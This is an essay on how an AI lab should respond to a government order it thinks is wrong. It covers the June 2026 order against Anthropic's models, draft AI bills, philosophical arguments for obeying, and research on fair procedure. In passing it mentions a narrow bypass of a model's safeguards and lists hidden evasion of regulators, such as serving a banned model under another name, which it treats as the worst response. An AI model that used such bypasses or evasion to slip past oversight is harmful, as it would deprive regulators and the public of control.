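# How a Safety-Focused AI Lab Should Respond to an Oversight Order It Believes Is Wrong

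## Oversight orders, how they can be wrong, and the ways to respond

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it was complying but disagreed with the order. As Anthropic understood it, the government had learned of a narrow way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but other public models could find the same software flaws without a bypass. Anthropic still supported giving government a similar power, to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

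Any company that asks for oversight can expect to eventually receive an order it believes is wrong. The regulator may have made a mistake, or the company may be wrong to think so. The company can obey, object, sue, refuse or disobey, and the right choice depends a good deal on the kind of order and what is wrong with it.

### What an oversight order is

An oversight order is a binding instruction from a public authority to a particular company about what the company may or must do. It is easy to confuse with a general law, a customer's demand or an official request.

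A general law applies to everyone who fits its definitions. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are general laws that cover large AI developers. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists them as transparency laws that the company supported. A company can anticipate such a law, argue against it in the legislature and prepare for it. An order names one company and usually one product, and it rests on what the authority currently believes about that product, so disputes over orders are often about evidence.

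A government agency that buys AI can also make demands as a customer. The company may decline and lose the sale, as with any other buyer. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon began this way, over limits on the military use of Claude.

Some government requests have no legal force. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers of the most capable models to give the government access for 30 days before release. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers that summer, after a government request. If refusing would not itself break the law, the company has received a request, however senior the official who made it.

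The test can give a clear answer even when the politics are unclear. Spencer Fane argues that the June action against Anthropic, which was backed by criminal penalties, made the voluntary framework coercive in practice, since every developer now knows what may follow a refusal. That is a fair point about pressure, but pressure doesn't turn a request into an order. A company that treats the two alike gives up its legal freedom to refuse.

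### Orders to stop and orders to act

An order to stop forbids or suspends an activity, such as offering a model, training one or selling to some group of customers. An order to act requires an activity, such as removing a restriction, handing over data or building a tool. As a rough test, an order is an order to stop if the company could comply by doing nothing. The June letter required Anthropic to get a license before sharing the two models with any foreign national. Anthropic could comply by sharing the models with nobody, so the letter was an order to stop, even though its legal form was a licensing notice.

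The difference matters mostly because the order may turn out to be wrong. A company can restore a model it was wrongly ordered to withdraw. In the meantime, its customers lose a service, it loses revenue, and people who used the model to defend computer systems have to work without it. Some of those losses are permanent. But the company cannot take back data it has handed to an agency, or a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once somebody has copied them. An order to act also requires the company's own staff to do what they object to.

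Authorities often combine orders to stop with demands to act. Commerce lifted the June controls after Anthropic had made commitments about testing, reporting and access. A company can in principle decline such conditions and keep the product off the market, but a firm that depends on that product has little real choice.

### Four ways an order can be wrong

Suppose a company called Larkfield offers a model named Heron. A statute lets a federal agency hold a hearing and then suspend the public release of any model that poses a grave danger.

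*The order can be mistaken about the facts.* The agency's testers have transcripts that appear to show Heron giving working instructions for making a nerve agent. Larkfield tells the hearing that its logs contain no such conversation, but the agency trusts its testers and suspends Heron. The testers had mislabeled their files, and the transcripts came from another company's model.

Real disputes are seldom this clear, because they mix questions of fact with judgments about how much risk is too much. In June, Anthropic mainly objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users, which no one can settle by checking log files. A company usually knows best what its own records contain, but it has a much weaker claim to know better than a public authority how much danger the public should bear, especially when it earns money from the product.

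*The procedure can be unfair.* This time Heron does produce the instructions. An official orders it taken offline within the hour, gives no reasons, and then refuses for months to meet anyone from Larkfield. The order is correct, but the company still has a legitimate complaint. Short notice alone may not be a fault, since a real danger may require action before a hearing can be held, but refusing to hear the company afterwards is much harder to excuse.

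*The authority can exceed its legal power.* Suppose the agency tests Heron properly, hears Larkfield out, and correctly concludes that the successor now in training will be far more dangerous. It then orders Larkfield to stop the training. The statute covers only public release, so the agency has no right to give this order, even though stopping may be the wisest thing Larkfield could do.

*The order can require something wrong.* A new law lets the police compel AI companies to search their users' conversations, and the courts have upheld it. After a hearing, the police order Larkfield to identify every user who plans to attend a peaceful demonstration. The police are right about what the conversations contain, have followed the required procedure, and are acting within the law, but Larkfield's staff think complying would be wrong. Most orders of this kind are orders to act, but an order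 to stop can also qualify. For example, an agency might forbid Larkfield to warn its users about a flaw that is exposing their medical records.

Each of these invented orders fails on one count and passes on the other three, so none of the faults implies another. In practice they tend to occur together, since an agency that hears from nobody will get more facts wrong. A company that receives no reasons often cannot tell which fault an order has. According to Anthropic, the June letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and the company had to work out the likely reason from conversations and a report it believed to be the source. In such a case, a company that calls the order mistaken may mean only that the government has not shown its evidence, which could be poor or could be good but secret.

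American administrative law recognizes most of these faults. *The False Choice Between Creating Abundance and Constraining Autocracy* explains that the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how federal agencies act and how courts review them, lets harmed parties challenge action that is unconstitutional, exceeds statutory authority, or is arbitrary or capricious. The last ground covers decisions made without adequate evidence or reasoning. The same essay describes the Trump administration's attempt to halt a wind farm that was already 80% complete, which a court blocked a month later as arbitrary and capricious. The act also covers failures to follow required procedure. It provides no ground for challenging an order that is accurate, fair and lawful but demands something wrong. Unless the Constitution forbids what the order demands, a company has to object on moral grounds.

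### The possible responses

The responses below run roughly from least to most resistance.

1. Silent compliance: the company obeys and keeps its objections to itself.
2. Compliance under protest: it obeys in full, says openly that the order is wrong, and seeks its reversal.
3. Negotiation: it obeys while bargaining with the authority over narrower terms or the conditions for lifting the order.
4. Litigation with interim compliance: it asks a court to strike the order down, and obeys until the court decides.
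5. A request for a stay: it asks the court to suspend the order at once, before deciding the challenge. If the court agrees, the company may lawfully resume what it was doing.
6. Lawful refusal: it declines, and the law allows it to. Perhaps the demand was never binding, or the statute offers a way out, such as giving up a license or leaving a market.
7. Open disobedience: it breaks the order in public. This is civil disobedience if the company acts on principle, aims to change the law or policy and accepts the penalty.
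8. Hidden evasion: it pretends to comply and does not, for instance by serving the banned model under another name or keeping files from an inspector.

This list is ordered by how much of the decision each response leaves to public authorities. In the responses up to and including the request for a stay, the agency or a court has the last word, and the company obeys until one of them releases it. In lawful refusal, the company uses a choice that the law has left to it. In open disobedience, it puts its own judgment above a binding order, but the authority can see this and respond. Hidden evasion comes last because the authority doesn't know there is anything to respond to. Evasion can be as quiet as silent compliance, which is one reason that how loudly a company objects is a poor guide to how far it is resisting. The order is debatable, since quiet negotiation can be friendlier than a public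 protest and plenty of companies would put it first. Responses can also be combined, as when Anthropic protested and negotiated at the same time in June.

### What the companies have asked for

Anthropic has published the most detailed requests, and they have changed over six months. In the June essay, Amodei proposes regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes. Qualified third parties would test large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". When the June order ended, the company also asked for rules "codified in strong regulation and applied equally across frontier model developers" (*Redeploying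 Fable 5*, 2026).

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, in which the blocking power looked much smaller. The government could stop a model only if it posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that a court's blocking order would last 45 days. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court for the order, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The court would also have to consider how blocking the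 model would harm the developer, users and the public.

Safety advocates were furious. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. Hashim read the bill as a company's attempt to protect itself after a capricious executive had targeted it. That reading is persuasive, but while a judge who owes the agency no deference is a real safeguard against each fault in Larkfield's first three cases, such a judge also gives the benefit of the doubt to a developer that may be wrong about its own model. A company can sincerely support "a power to block" and still draft one that would hardly ever operate. Anthropic soon said that it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs conceded that the language overriding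 state laws was not precise enough.

Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five elements for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. The blocking power now covers "both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Decisions would go through "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that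 states can exceed, according to the extracts in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and holds that obeying AI legislation should not shield a company from liability. He still opposes a pause in development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project and wants much stricter limits, supports the blocking power but doubts that procedure can do all that Amodei hopes. Lifland writes that contested judgment calls look unavoidable given the state of risk-assessment science, but that government should have the power anyway because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh their own risks. The June quarrel over one jailbreak suggests that Lifland is right about judgment calls.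 If so, even a good statute will produce orders that a careful lab believes are wrong, and its main effect would be to reduce the number issued without reasons.

Other companies have been less specific. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future".

### What the US government can order in December 2026

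No federal statute gives an agency a general power to block an AI model because it is unsafe. Policy under President Trump has relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). The government does have a set of powers that Congress wrote for other purposes.

Export control is the strongest of them. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send a company an "is informed" letter, a formal notice that an item now needs a license. It sent one to Anthropic in June. Export control fits AI safety poorly because it covers who receives a technology and where, not whether a product is safe for Americans. The June letter affected American customers only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign ones. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts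 Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. Commerce later withdrew the controls but reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Congress also exempted most action under this statute from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the ordinary route for complaints about facts and procedure.

The Defense Department has a different tool, the supply-chain risk designation, which is a finding that a supplier's products endanger national security systems. The designation excludes the supplier from some or all government work. It punishes a company for refusing, though it doesn't strictly order the company to do anything.

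The White House also exerts pressure, though its legal status is less definite. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and Irwin say that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

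That bill is one of three serious proposals before Congress. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block a release; emergency halting orders available almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
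| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | No release of an advanced model without approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | Government can block dangerous models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE draft would cover more than release decisions. Hashim and colleagues note that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, require companies to keep capability growth within set bounds and maintain a given level of human oversight. An instruction to maintain oversight is a fairly benign example of an order to act.

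None of the three is law, and the past year gives little reason to expect that to change quickly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills came out of committee over the summer and none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senator John Kennedy's "kill switch" bill and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence had no timetable for a vote either, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

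The next order to stop is therefore still most likely to come through export controls. On August 3, five senators wrote to ask the administration what standards it applies when it restricts a model, which legal authorities it plans to use, and how a company can challenge the decision. The Commerce letter that ended the June controls does not address these questions. Spencer Fane found that the letter neither defines criteria for reimposing the controls nor guarantees any process if they are reimposed.

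## Why obey an order one believes is mistaken

A company that disobeys a binding order risks fines, prosecution and lost government business, so prudence alone will usually make it comply. Philosophers ask whether it would have any reason to comply if nobody could punish it. Their question concerns legitimacy in the sense of a right to rule. (Social researchers use the same word for people's belief that an authority deserves obedience, and a government can have either one without the other.)

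A legitimate order gives its recipient a reason to act that doesn't depend on the merits of what it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) calls this a content-independent reason. Parents rely on such reasons when they say "because I said so". If oversight orders never gave companies such reasons, a company would follow only the orders it agreed with, and a regulator would have about as much power as a consultant. But on some accounts, a government can be right to issue and enforce an order that nobody has a duty to obey. So even a convincing defense of the Commerce Department's decision to send its June letter would leave open whether Anthropic had a moral duty to comply.

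### Deferring to a better judge

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the most influential account of when such a duty exists, mainly in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Raz called it the service conception, because authorities on this view serve people by helping them do what they already have reason to do. The argument runs as follows:

1. An authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to the people it commands. Larkfield, the invented developer of the Heron model, has reason not to help anyone make a nerve agent whether or not a regulator exists.
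2. An authority is legitimate for someone who is "likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by following its orders than by acting directly on those reasons.
3. A legitimate order replaces the reasons behind it. The regulator has already counted those reasons, so a company that weighs them again alongside the order counts them twice.
4. Therefore, if the agency judges the dangers of AI models better than Larkfield does, Larkfield should suspend Heron on the agency's order, even if its own staff have concluded that Heron is safe.

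Someone who knows less can still be the better judge. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, imagines two doctors, Dave and Eboo. Dave is ill and knows slightly more about his illness than Eboo does, but he is emotionally involved in the case. If Eboo's judgment is less biased, Dave will do better by following Eboo's orders, and on Raz's account Eboo has authority over him. A lab assessing its own flagship model is in much the same position as Dave.

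An authority can be useful even if its judgment is no better than that of the people it directs. Drivers in a country all need to keep to the same side of the road, for example, but it hardly matters which. Raz thought the ability to secure coordination was a major source of political authority, perhaps the main one. AI developers face a similar problem if none would accept a delay unless its rivals did too.

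The problem is that the agency may be bad at its job. Dave's mother, who has no medical training and likes to recommend folk remedies, has no authority over what medicine he takes. An export-control official who has never evaluated a language model may be more like her than like Eboo. Raz accepted this consequence. On the service conception, authority covers only some people on some subjects, and Raz doubted that states have nearly as much of it as they claim. This is awkward for AI, because an agency might have authority over a startup with no safety team but none over the most advanced developers, whose models are the most dangerous.

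The service conception can partly resolve this difficulty, because technical skill is only one part of the comparison between government and lab. A government may hold intelligence the lab has never seen. It can bind the lab's rivals, and it doesn't lose revenue when a model goes offline. These advantages could make up for a large gap in expertise, but not for a total lack of it. An agency that couldn't tell a real jailbreak from a hoax would have no authority over anyone on that subject.

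Other critics attack the third premise. They find it irrational to ignore the facts of a case just because somebody has issued an order. Raz replied that people should make exceptions only for clear mistakes, which they can recognize without redoing the whole assessment. An order to suspend a model that Larkfield retired last year is clearly mistaken. If Larkfield needs three weeks of analysis to show that the agency overestimated Heron's risk, the mistake may be large but it isn't clear, and Larkfield should obey while it makes its case.

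Even a legitimate order replaces only some of the recipient's own reasons for acting. A manager's instruction can settle which task an employee should do first without settling whether the task is dangerous or immoral. Similarly, an agency can decide for Larkfield how much risk a release poses without settling whether Larkfield's engineers should help the police identify peaceful demonstrators.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall raises a different problem, using the example of a financial adviser. A client would make more money by following the adviser's instructions, but the adviser has no standing to demand obedience. Raz could answer that people are free not to pursue money, whereas a lab is not free to disregard the safety of others. But suppose an independent testing group judged AI risks better than both Larkfield and the agency. Most people would say that the group could advise Larkfield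 but not command it. The critics whom Raz answers in *The Problem of Authority* conclude that political authority needs some special bond between rulers and ruled, which democratic theorists think they can identify.

### Settling disagreements together

Thomas Christiano's version of the democratic argument begins with the fact that people who share a society need common rules but disagree about what those rules should be. Nobody can get exactly the rules they want without somebody else losing out, and everyone's judgment is fallible. Christiano adds the moral premise that a society must treat its members as equals in a way they can all see, which it does by giving them an equal say in the decision. Someone who then sets the result aside claims a right to decide that overrides everyone else's equal right. So the losers have a duty to go along with decisions they think are mistaken.

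The duty to obey a democratic decision holds even when the people who lost are right. Viehoff writes in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that if democratic decisions have authority for me, I must abide by them "even if my belief is true". Viehoff rejects the popular argument that a person who disobeys gives their own opinion special weight. If Larkfield keeps Heron online because Heron is safe, it is acting on Heron's safety and need not think its own opinion counts for more than anyone else's. Viehoff instead bases democratic authority on the fact that nobody has more of a say than anybody else. This reasoning fits AI companies fairly well, because a few executives who can release a model to hundreds of millions of people already have an outsized say over risks that everyone shares, and they would have even more if they disobeyed.

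But Congress did not write the June letter. The democratic argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, gives independent authority only to the legislature and treats executive agencies as instruments for carrying out its decisions. Congress authorized export controls on sensitive technology, not the withdrawal of AI models from American users for safety reasons. When an agency plainly exceeds its statute, as in the case where Larkfield's regulator halts training under a law that covers only public release, the democratic argument does not support the order. If anything, it counts against the official, who has replaced the public's judgment with their own.

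A defender of the agency has two replies. First, legislatures cannot vote on every product, so they have to delegate, and a common decision can often reach a particular company only through a delegated one. Second, people disagree about whether an official has exceeded a statute, just as they disagree about the statute's merits. Courts exist to settle such disagreements, and if each company settled them for itself, the original problem would return. The second reply works well where a company can get a hearing. It is weaker for export controls, because Congress exempted most of them from the ordinary route of judicial review.

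Democratic authority also has limits, which come from the same principle that justifies it. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano argues that the principle of public equality grounds both democracy and liberal rights, and so explains why a majority may not override certain rights. The order to identify demonstrators arguably exceeds those limits, since it interferes with the political participation that gives the legislature its authority.

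These arguments concern what citizens owe one another, and a company is not a citizen. Robert Reich, a former US labor secretary, has argued that companies are not moral agents. An essay in HuffPost points out that companies might then have no moral duty to obey the law, and could decide whether to comply by weighing risks and benefits. The essay rejects Reich's premise, arguing that a corporation is an organization and not just a bundle of contracts. Whichever view is right, the people who decide for Larkfield are moral agents, and most of them have a vote. If they use the company's resources to override a public decision, they take far more influence over it than their votes give them.

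The philosopher Abraham Singer reaches a similar conclusion by considering the duties that come with a role. ECGI's *business ethics is inherently political*, a review of a lecture Singer gave in March 2026, retells the story of a mayor who awarded a city contract to his son and said that a father has a duty to help his son. The mayor was right about fathers but had forgotten the duties of his office. Society likewise licenses companies to pursue profit, but that license doesn't extend to undermining the democratic rules that justify it. This argument is strong against a lab that disobeys to protect its revenue, but much weaker against one that refuses an order because obeying would endanger people.

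### Fair play and just institutions

The principle of fair play, which H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls developed in the mid-twentieth century, holds that people who benefit when others restrict their own freedom under shared rules owe their fair share in return. Dagger's *Authority, Legitimacy, and the Obligation to Obey the Law* uses this principle to defend the traditional view that legitimate authority brings a duty to obey. Applied to AI, the argument is that a lab is free riding if it ignores oversight orders while benefiting from its rivals' obedience, which makes accidents less likely and gives the public more reason to trust the industry.

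Robert Nozick replied with an example in which neighbors take turns entertaining everyone over a loudspeaker, and one day your turn comes. You have enjoyed the broadcasts but never asked for them, and Nozick thought you owed nothing. George Klosko answered that some benefits are so important that not having asked for them is no excuse. In his example, neighbors take on burdens to protect one another, and a resident does wrong by relying on their protection while skipping the work because it is tiresome. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* suggests that Klosko's argument really rests on a duty to help supply essential goods rather than on fairness.

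A lab that has lobbied for oversight can't easily use Nozick's excuse that it never asked for the benefit. But the principle of fair play requires only a fair share, and an order, like a tax law, can demand more than that. If Anthropic was right in June that other public models could find the same software flaws, the government had put a burden on one company that its competitors escaped. In that case, fair play was a poor reason for Anthropic to obey, though it may have had other good reasons.

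Rawls later preferred a simpler basis for obedience. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions, whether or not they have agreed to, and that people fulfill this duty by obeying a reasonably just state. The duty does not require every decision of the state to be right, so it still applies to a mistaken order from a reasonably just agency, though not to an order from an agency that officials routinely use to punish their critics.

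A. John Simmons objects that the duty doesn't pick out any particular institution. Amnesty International does good work, but it can't charge you dues if you never joined, and you may prefer to give to another charity. A lab that funds safety research and invites outside evaluators to test its models could similarly argue that it may already do its part and owe nothing to the Commerce Department. Jeremy Waldron and others reply that some goods require a single coordinating institution, so people can't supply them by each supporting the institution they prefer. Common safety limits seem to be such a good, because developers won't have them if each chooses its own limits and its own judge of whether it has met them.

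Philosophers who defend a duty to obey the law usually also have to explain why it holds when one citizen's disobedience makes no discernible difference to the state, as when a driver stops at a red light on an empty road. This difficulty mostly disappears for frontier AI because only a few companies build the most capable models. If one of them defies its regulator, a large part of the industry is outside the regulatory system.

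### The anarchist reply

Philosophical anarchists deny any general duty to obey the law. Robert Paul Wolff, whose version Gur (2024) examines in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, argued that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. He held that people must always act on their own assessment of right and wrong, and that someone who obeys an order because of who gave it fails in this duty.

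Raz's defenders answer that a person can decide autonomously to defer, as Dave does when he accepts that he is a poor judge of his own illness. Raz allowed that in some matters, such as choosing one's friends, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, but it is hard to see how the risk a company imposes on strangers could be one of them. Wolff's argument also applies poorly to companies, because a company has no conscience to protect. Its employees do have consciences, and the argument is strongest when an order to act requires an individual engineer to do something they think is wrong.

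Simmons takes the more moderate view that only consent can create a duty to obey, and that few people have ever consented. Some AI companies have asked the government to regulate them, which raises the unusual question of whether they have consented. Anthropic asked for a statutory power with a transparent and fair procedure, but that is hardly consent to an unexplained letter under a different law. The commitments it made to have the June controls lifted are closer to consent. Anthropic made them under heavy pressure, but pressure doesn't always cancel a promise. Soldiers who promise to lay down their arms in return for their lives, for example, are still bound by that promise.

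Even if the anarchists are right, a lab isn't free to do as it likes. Viehoff notes that people with no duty to obey a law may still have to do what it requires because it would be wrong not to. If Heron really does help people make nerve agents, Larkfield must withdraw it, whether or not the agency that gave the order has any authority. So on the anarchist view, Larkfield has to decide for itself whether Heron gives such help, and the practical question is how far it can trust its own answer.

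### Why a lab should discount its own confidence

A lab usually gains if its objection to an order turns out to be right, because it keeps its revenue and its lead over competitors, and its staff may own shares. Raz gave "the danger that my judgment will be affected by bias" as a reason for deferring to authority, and a financial stake in the outcome increases that danger. The lab's bias need not involve dishonesty, since people look harder for flaws in unwelcome conclusions than in welcome ones, often without noticing.

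Suppose, for illustration, that half of all orders to stop are wrong and that Larkfield objects to 95% of the wrong ones. Because its judgment leans toward its own products, it also objects to 60% of the right ones. When Larkfield objects, the chance that the order is wrong rises from 50% to only about 61%, however certain its executives feel. That chance would reach 95% only if Larkfield objected to no more than 5% of the right orders. A lab can roughly estimate how often it would object to right orders from how often it has accepted unwelcome findings about its models.

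The lab also chose much of the evidence, since its staff decided which tests to run on the model, how hard to probe it and when to stop. An agency may have other evidence, some of it secret. The lab therefore has reason to be humble about its view, but the agency also has reason to explain itself, because the lab cannot correct its view using evidence it has not seen.

Finally, rival labs would reason the same way. An early version of this point appears in Plato's *Crito*, where Socrates, discussing whether to escape from prison, asks whether a city can survive if its courts' verdicts are "nullified and set at naught by private individuals" (as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*). *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure* relies on a limited form of Kant's universal law test, under which a person must be able to consistently endorse others doing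 the same thing. Larkfield wants oversight partly because it doesn't trust its competitors to judge their own models, so it can't consistently endorse a rule that lets all developers disobey orders they feel sure are wrong.

The risk of disobeying orders grows with the number of labs. Suppose a regulator correctly orders five developers to stop a dangerous kind of training, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should carry on. The chance that at least one carries on is 41%. If one lab is enough to cause a disaster, letting each lab disobey orders it believes are mistaken is unsafe, even if it looks fairly safe for any single lab. The lab that disobeys will probably be the one that has made the worst mistake.

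The agency may still be wrong. Officials have biases too, and may want to look tough, favor a competitor or punish a company that has criticized them. An agency that gives no reasons, or has often had to withdraw its orders, deserves less trust than one with a good record. The lab should correct for its own bias and estimate the agency's reliability honestly. Sometimes it will still be fairly confident that the order is wrong.

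### When technical knowledge deserves weight

A lab's word deserves weight on facts about its own systems, such as what its logs contain, but much less on whether a risk is acceptable, since engineers aren't trained to judge how many safeguard failures the public should tolerate.

Claims that outsiders can check also deserve more weight. A competent tester with no stake in the result could check Anthropic's claim about other public models by running the comparison. The lab's objection is also more credible if the lab committed to a standard before the order arrived, or if experts who would benefit from the order agree that it is mistaken. Its claims need little discounting when it argues against its own interest, for instance by telling an agency that an order is too weak.

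Even if the lab knows more than the agency, the natural way to use that knowledge is to persuade the agency or a court. Being right about a safeguard does not by itself give the lab's engineers a good reason to act before anyone has heard them.

### A threshold for disobedience

A simple model brings these considerations together. Suppose that a company can only obey or disobey. It should disobey only if

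p × C > (1 − p) × L + D

Here p is the chance that the order is wrong, after the company discounts its own confidence. C is the harm of obeying a wrong order, and L is the harm of disobeying a right one. D is the damage that disobedience does to the institution of oversight whether or not the order was right, for example by encouraging other companies to disobey. Rearranged, the rule is to disobey only if p is greater than (L + D) / (C + L).

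The numbers below are illustrative. In the first two rows, the agency orders Larkfield to suspend Heron. If the order is wrong, customers lose a useful service for a while, which counts as 1 unit of harm. If the order is right and Larkfield ignores it, the expected harm is 20 units. In the last row, the agency orders Larkfield to do something dangerous, such as removing the safeguards that keep Heron from explaining how to make a nerve agent.

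| Order | C | L | D | Disobey only if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend Heron, ignoring damage to the institution | 1 | 20 | 0 | about 95% |
| Suspend Heron, counting that damage | 1 | 20 | 2 | never |
| Remove a vital safeguard | 20 | 1 | 2 | about 14% |

Larkfield's 61% from the earlier calculation is far below the first threshold. In the second row, even certainty would not justify disobedience, because obeying a wrong order does 1 unit of harm and disobeying does at least 2. The same is true whenever disobedience would damage the institution at least as much as obeying a wrong order would do harm. In the third row, obeying a wrong order does more harm than disobeying, and a modest chance that the order is wrong is enough to justify disobedience. The kind of order therefore matters far more than how sure the lab is that it is wrong.

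The model is only as reliable as its inputs, which the lab supplies. A lab that wants to keep Heron online can say that suspending it would endanger every hospital that uses it to defend its computers, which raises C and lowers the threshold. The discount for bias therefore has to apply to C, L and D as well as to p.

"Wrong" must also mean wrong about the danger. Larkfield could be certain that the order to halt training was unlawful and still cause the harm L by disobeying, because the order was right about the danger. Replacing p with the chance that the order is unlawful would hide this. Unlawfulness probably changes D, since openly resisting officials who exceed their powers might strengthen a system of oversight, though hidden evasion would almost always weaken it.

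The formula also adds together harms that fall on different people, as if a loss to Larkfield's shareholders and a risk to the public were interchangeable. A follower of Raz would object to using the formula at all, because a company that runs the calculation for every order is deciding again what the order was supposed to settle. It makes more sense to keep the formula for exceptional cases. A company that passes the formula's test would still have to meet the separate conditions philosophers set for civil disobedience.

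The most serious omission is that companies can do more than simply obey or disobey. Larkfield can obey under protest, or obey and sue, and either may get a wrong order reversed before it has done all its harm. If a challenge would prevent a share s of the harm C, disobedience has to be better than obeying while challenging the order, so C in the formula shrinks to (1 − s) × C. For example, if a challenge would prevent 80% of the harm in the third row, the threshold rises from 14% to 60%. But once Larkfield has removed the safeguard and somebody has the instructions for the nerve agent, winning in court cannot take them back. For such an order, s is close to zero unless a judge grants a stay before the company has to act.

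## What research on fair procedure shows about firms and regulators

Since the 1970s, psychologists and criminologists have studied why people and firms obey authorities, and they have found that much of the reason is how the authority treats them. They use "legitimacy" to mean the belief that an authority deserves obedience, not a right to rule. Whether a company ought to obey an order it thinks is wrong is a separate question, which philosophers study.

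Larkfield's executives may feel bound by an order that the regulator had no power to give if it is courteous and hears the company out. They may also want to fight a correct order because an official suspended Heron in a one-line email. A lab can use this research to check its own judgment, because some of its confidence that an order is wrong may be resentment at how the order arrived.

### Tyler's theory

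The psychologist Tom Tyler developed the best-known theory of fair procedure and obedience, mainly in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). It runs as follows:

1. An authority makes and applies its decisions fairly.
2. The people it deals with come to trust it and believe that it is legitimate.
3. They therefore feel a duty to obey it.
4. They obey, even when a decision goes against them and nobody is watching.

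The main rival explanation is deterrence theory, which holds that people obey because they fear being caught and punished. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, accept that threats can work, but only while the authority keeps watching. They add that threats can also reduce people's existing willingness to obey. The dependence on monitoring matters for AI because much of what a lab does, such as training a model for internal use, is hard for an agency to see.

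Tyler's original evidence came from telephone interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents, 804 of whom he interviewed again a year later. He asked about their experiences with the police and courts and about their own law-breaking, which people are reluctant to admit. In the first round, all 1,575 said they had never taken inexpensive items from a store without paying, so in the second round he added answers such as "almost never". In later work with Yuen Huo, about 30% of people who had called the police for help said the police hadn't solved the problem, but callers still judged the police mainly by how fairly they handled the request.

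Tyler argues that fair treatment matters because it shows people that they are valued members of a group. If so, it should matter less when the authority belongs to another group. In one experiment that Tyler and Mentovich describe, an experimenter was rude to students at the University of California, Berkeley, while wearing either a Berkeley or a Stanford sweater. The students' self-esteem fell only when the sweater was from Berkeley. An AI executive who sees officials as outsiders with no understanding of the technology may react to them much as the students reacted to the experimenter in the Stanford sweater, in which case good manners from the agency won't achieve much.

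Researchers divide fair procedure in several ways. *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) uses six facets taken from Tyler and the psychologist Gerald Leventhal. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Facet | What it requires | A failure in Larkfield's case |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The authority treats similar firms alike | It suspends Heron but leaves an equally dangerous rival online |
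| Accuracy | It does what is necessary to get the decision right | It never checks whether its testers labeled their files correctly |
| Correctability | The firm can take a complaint about unfair treatment to another body | No court or panel will hear Larkfield |
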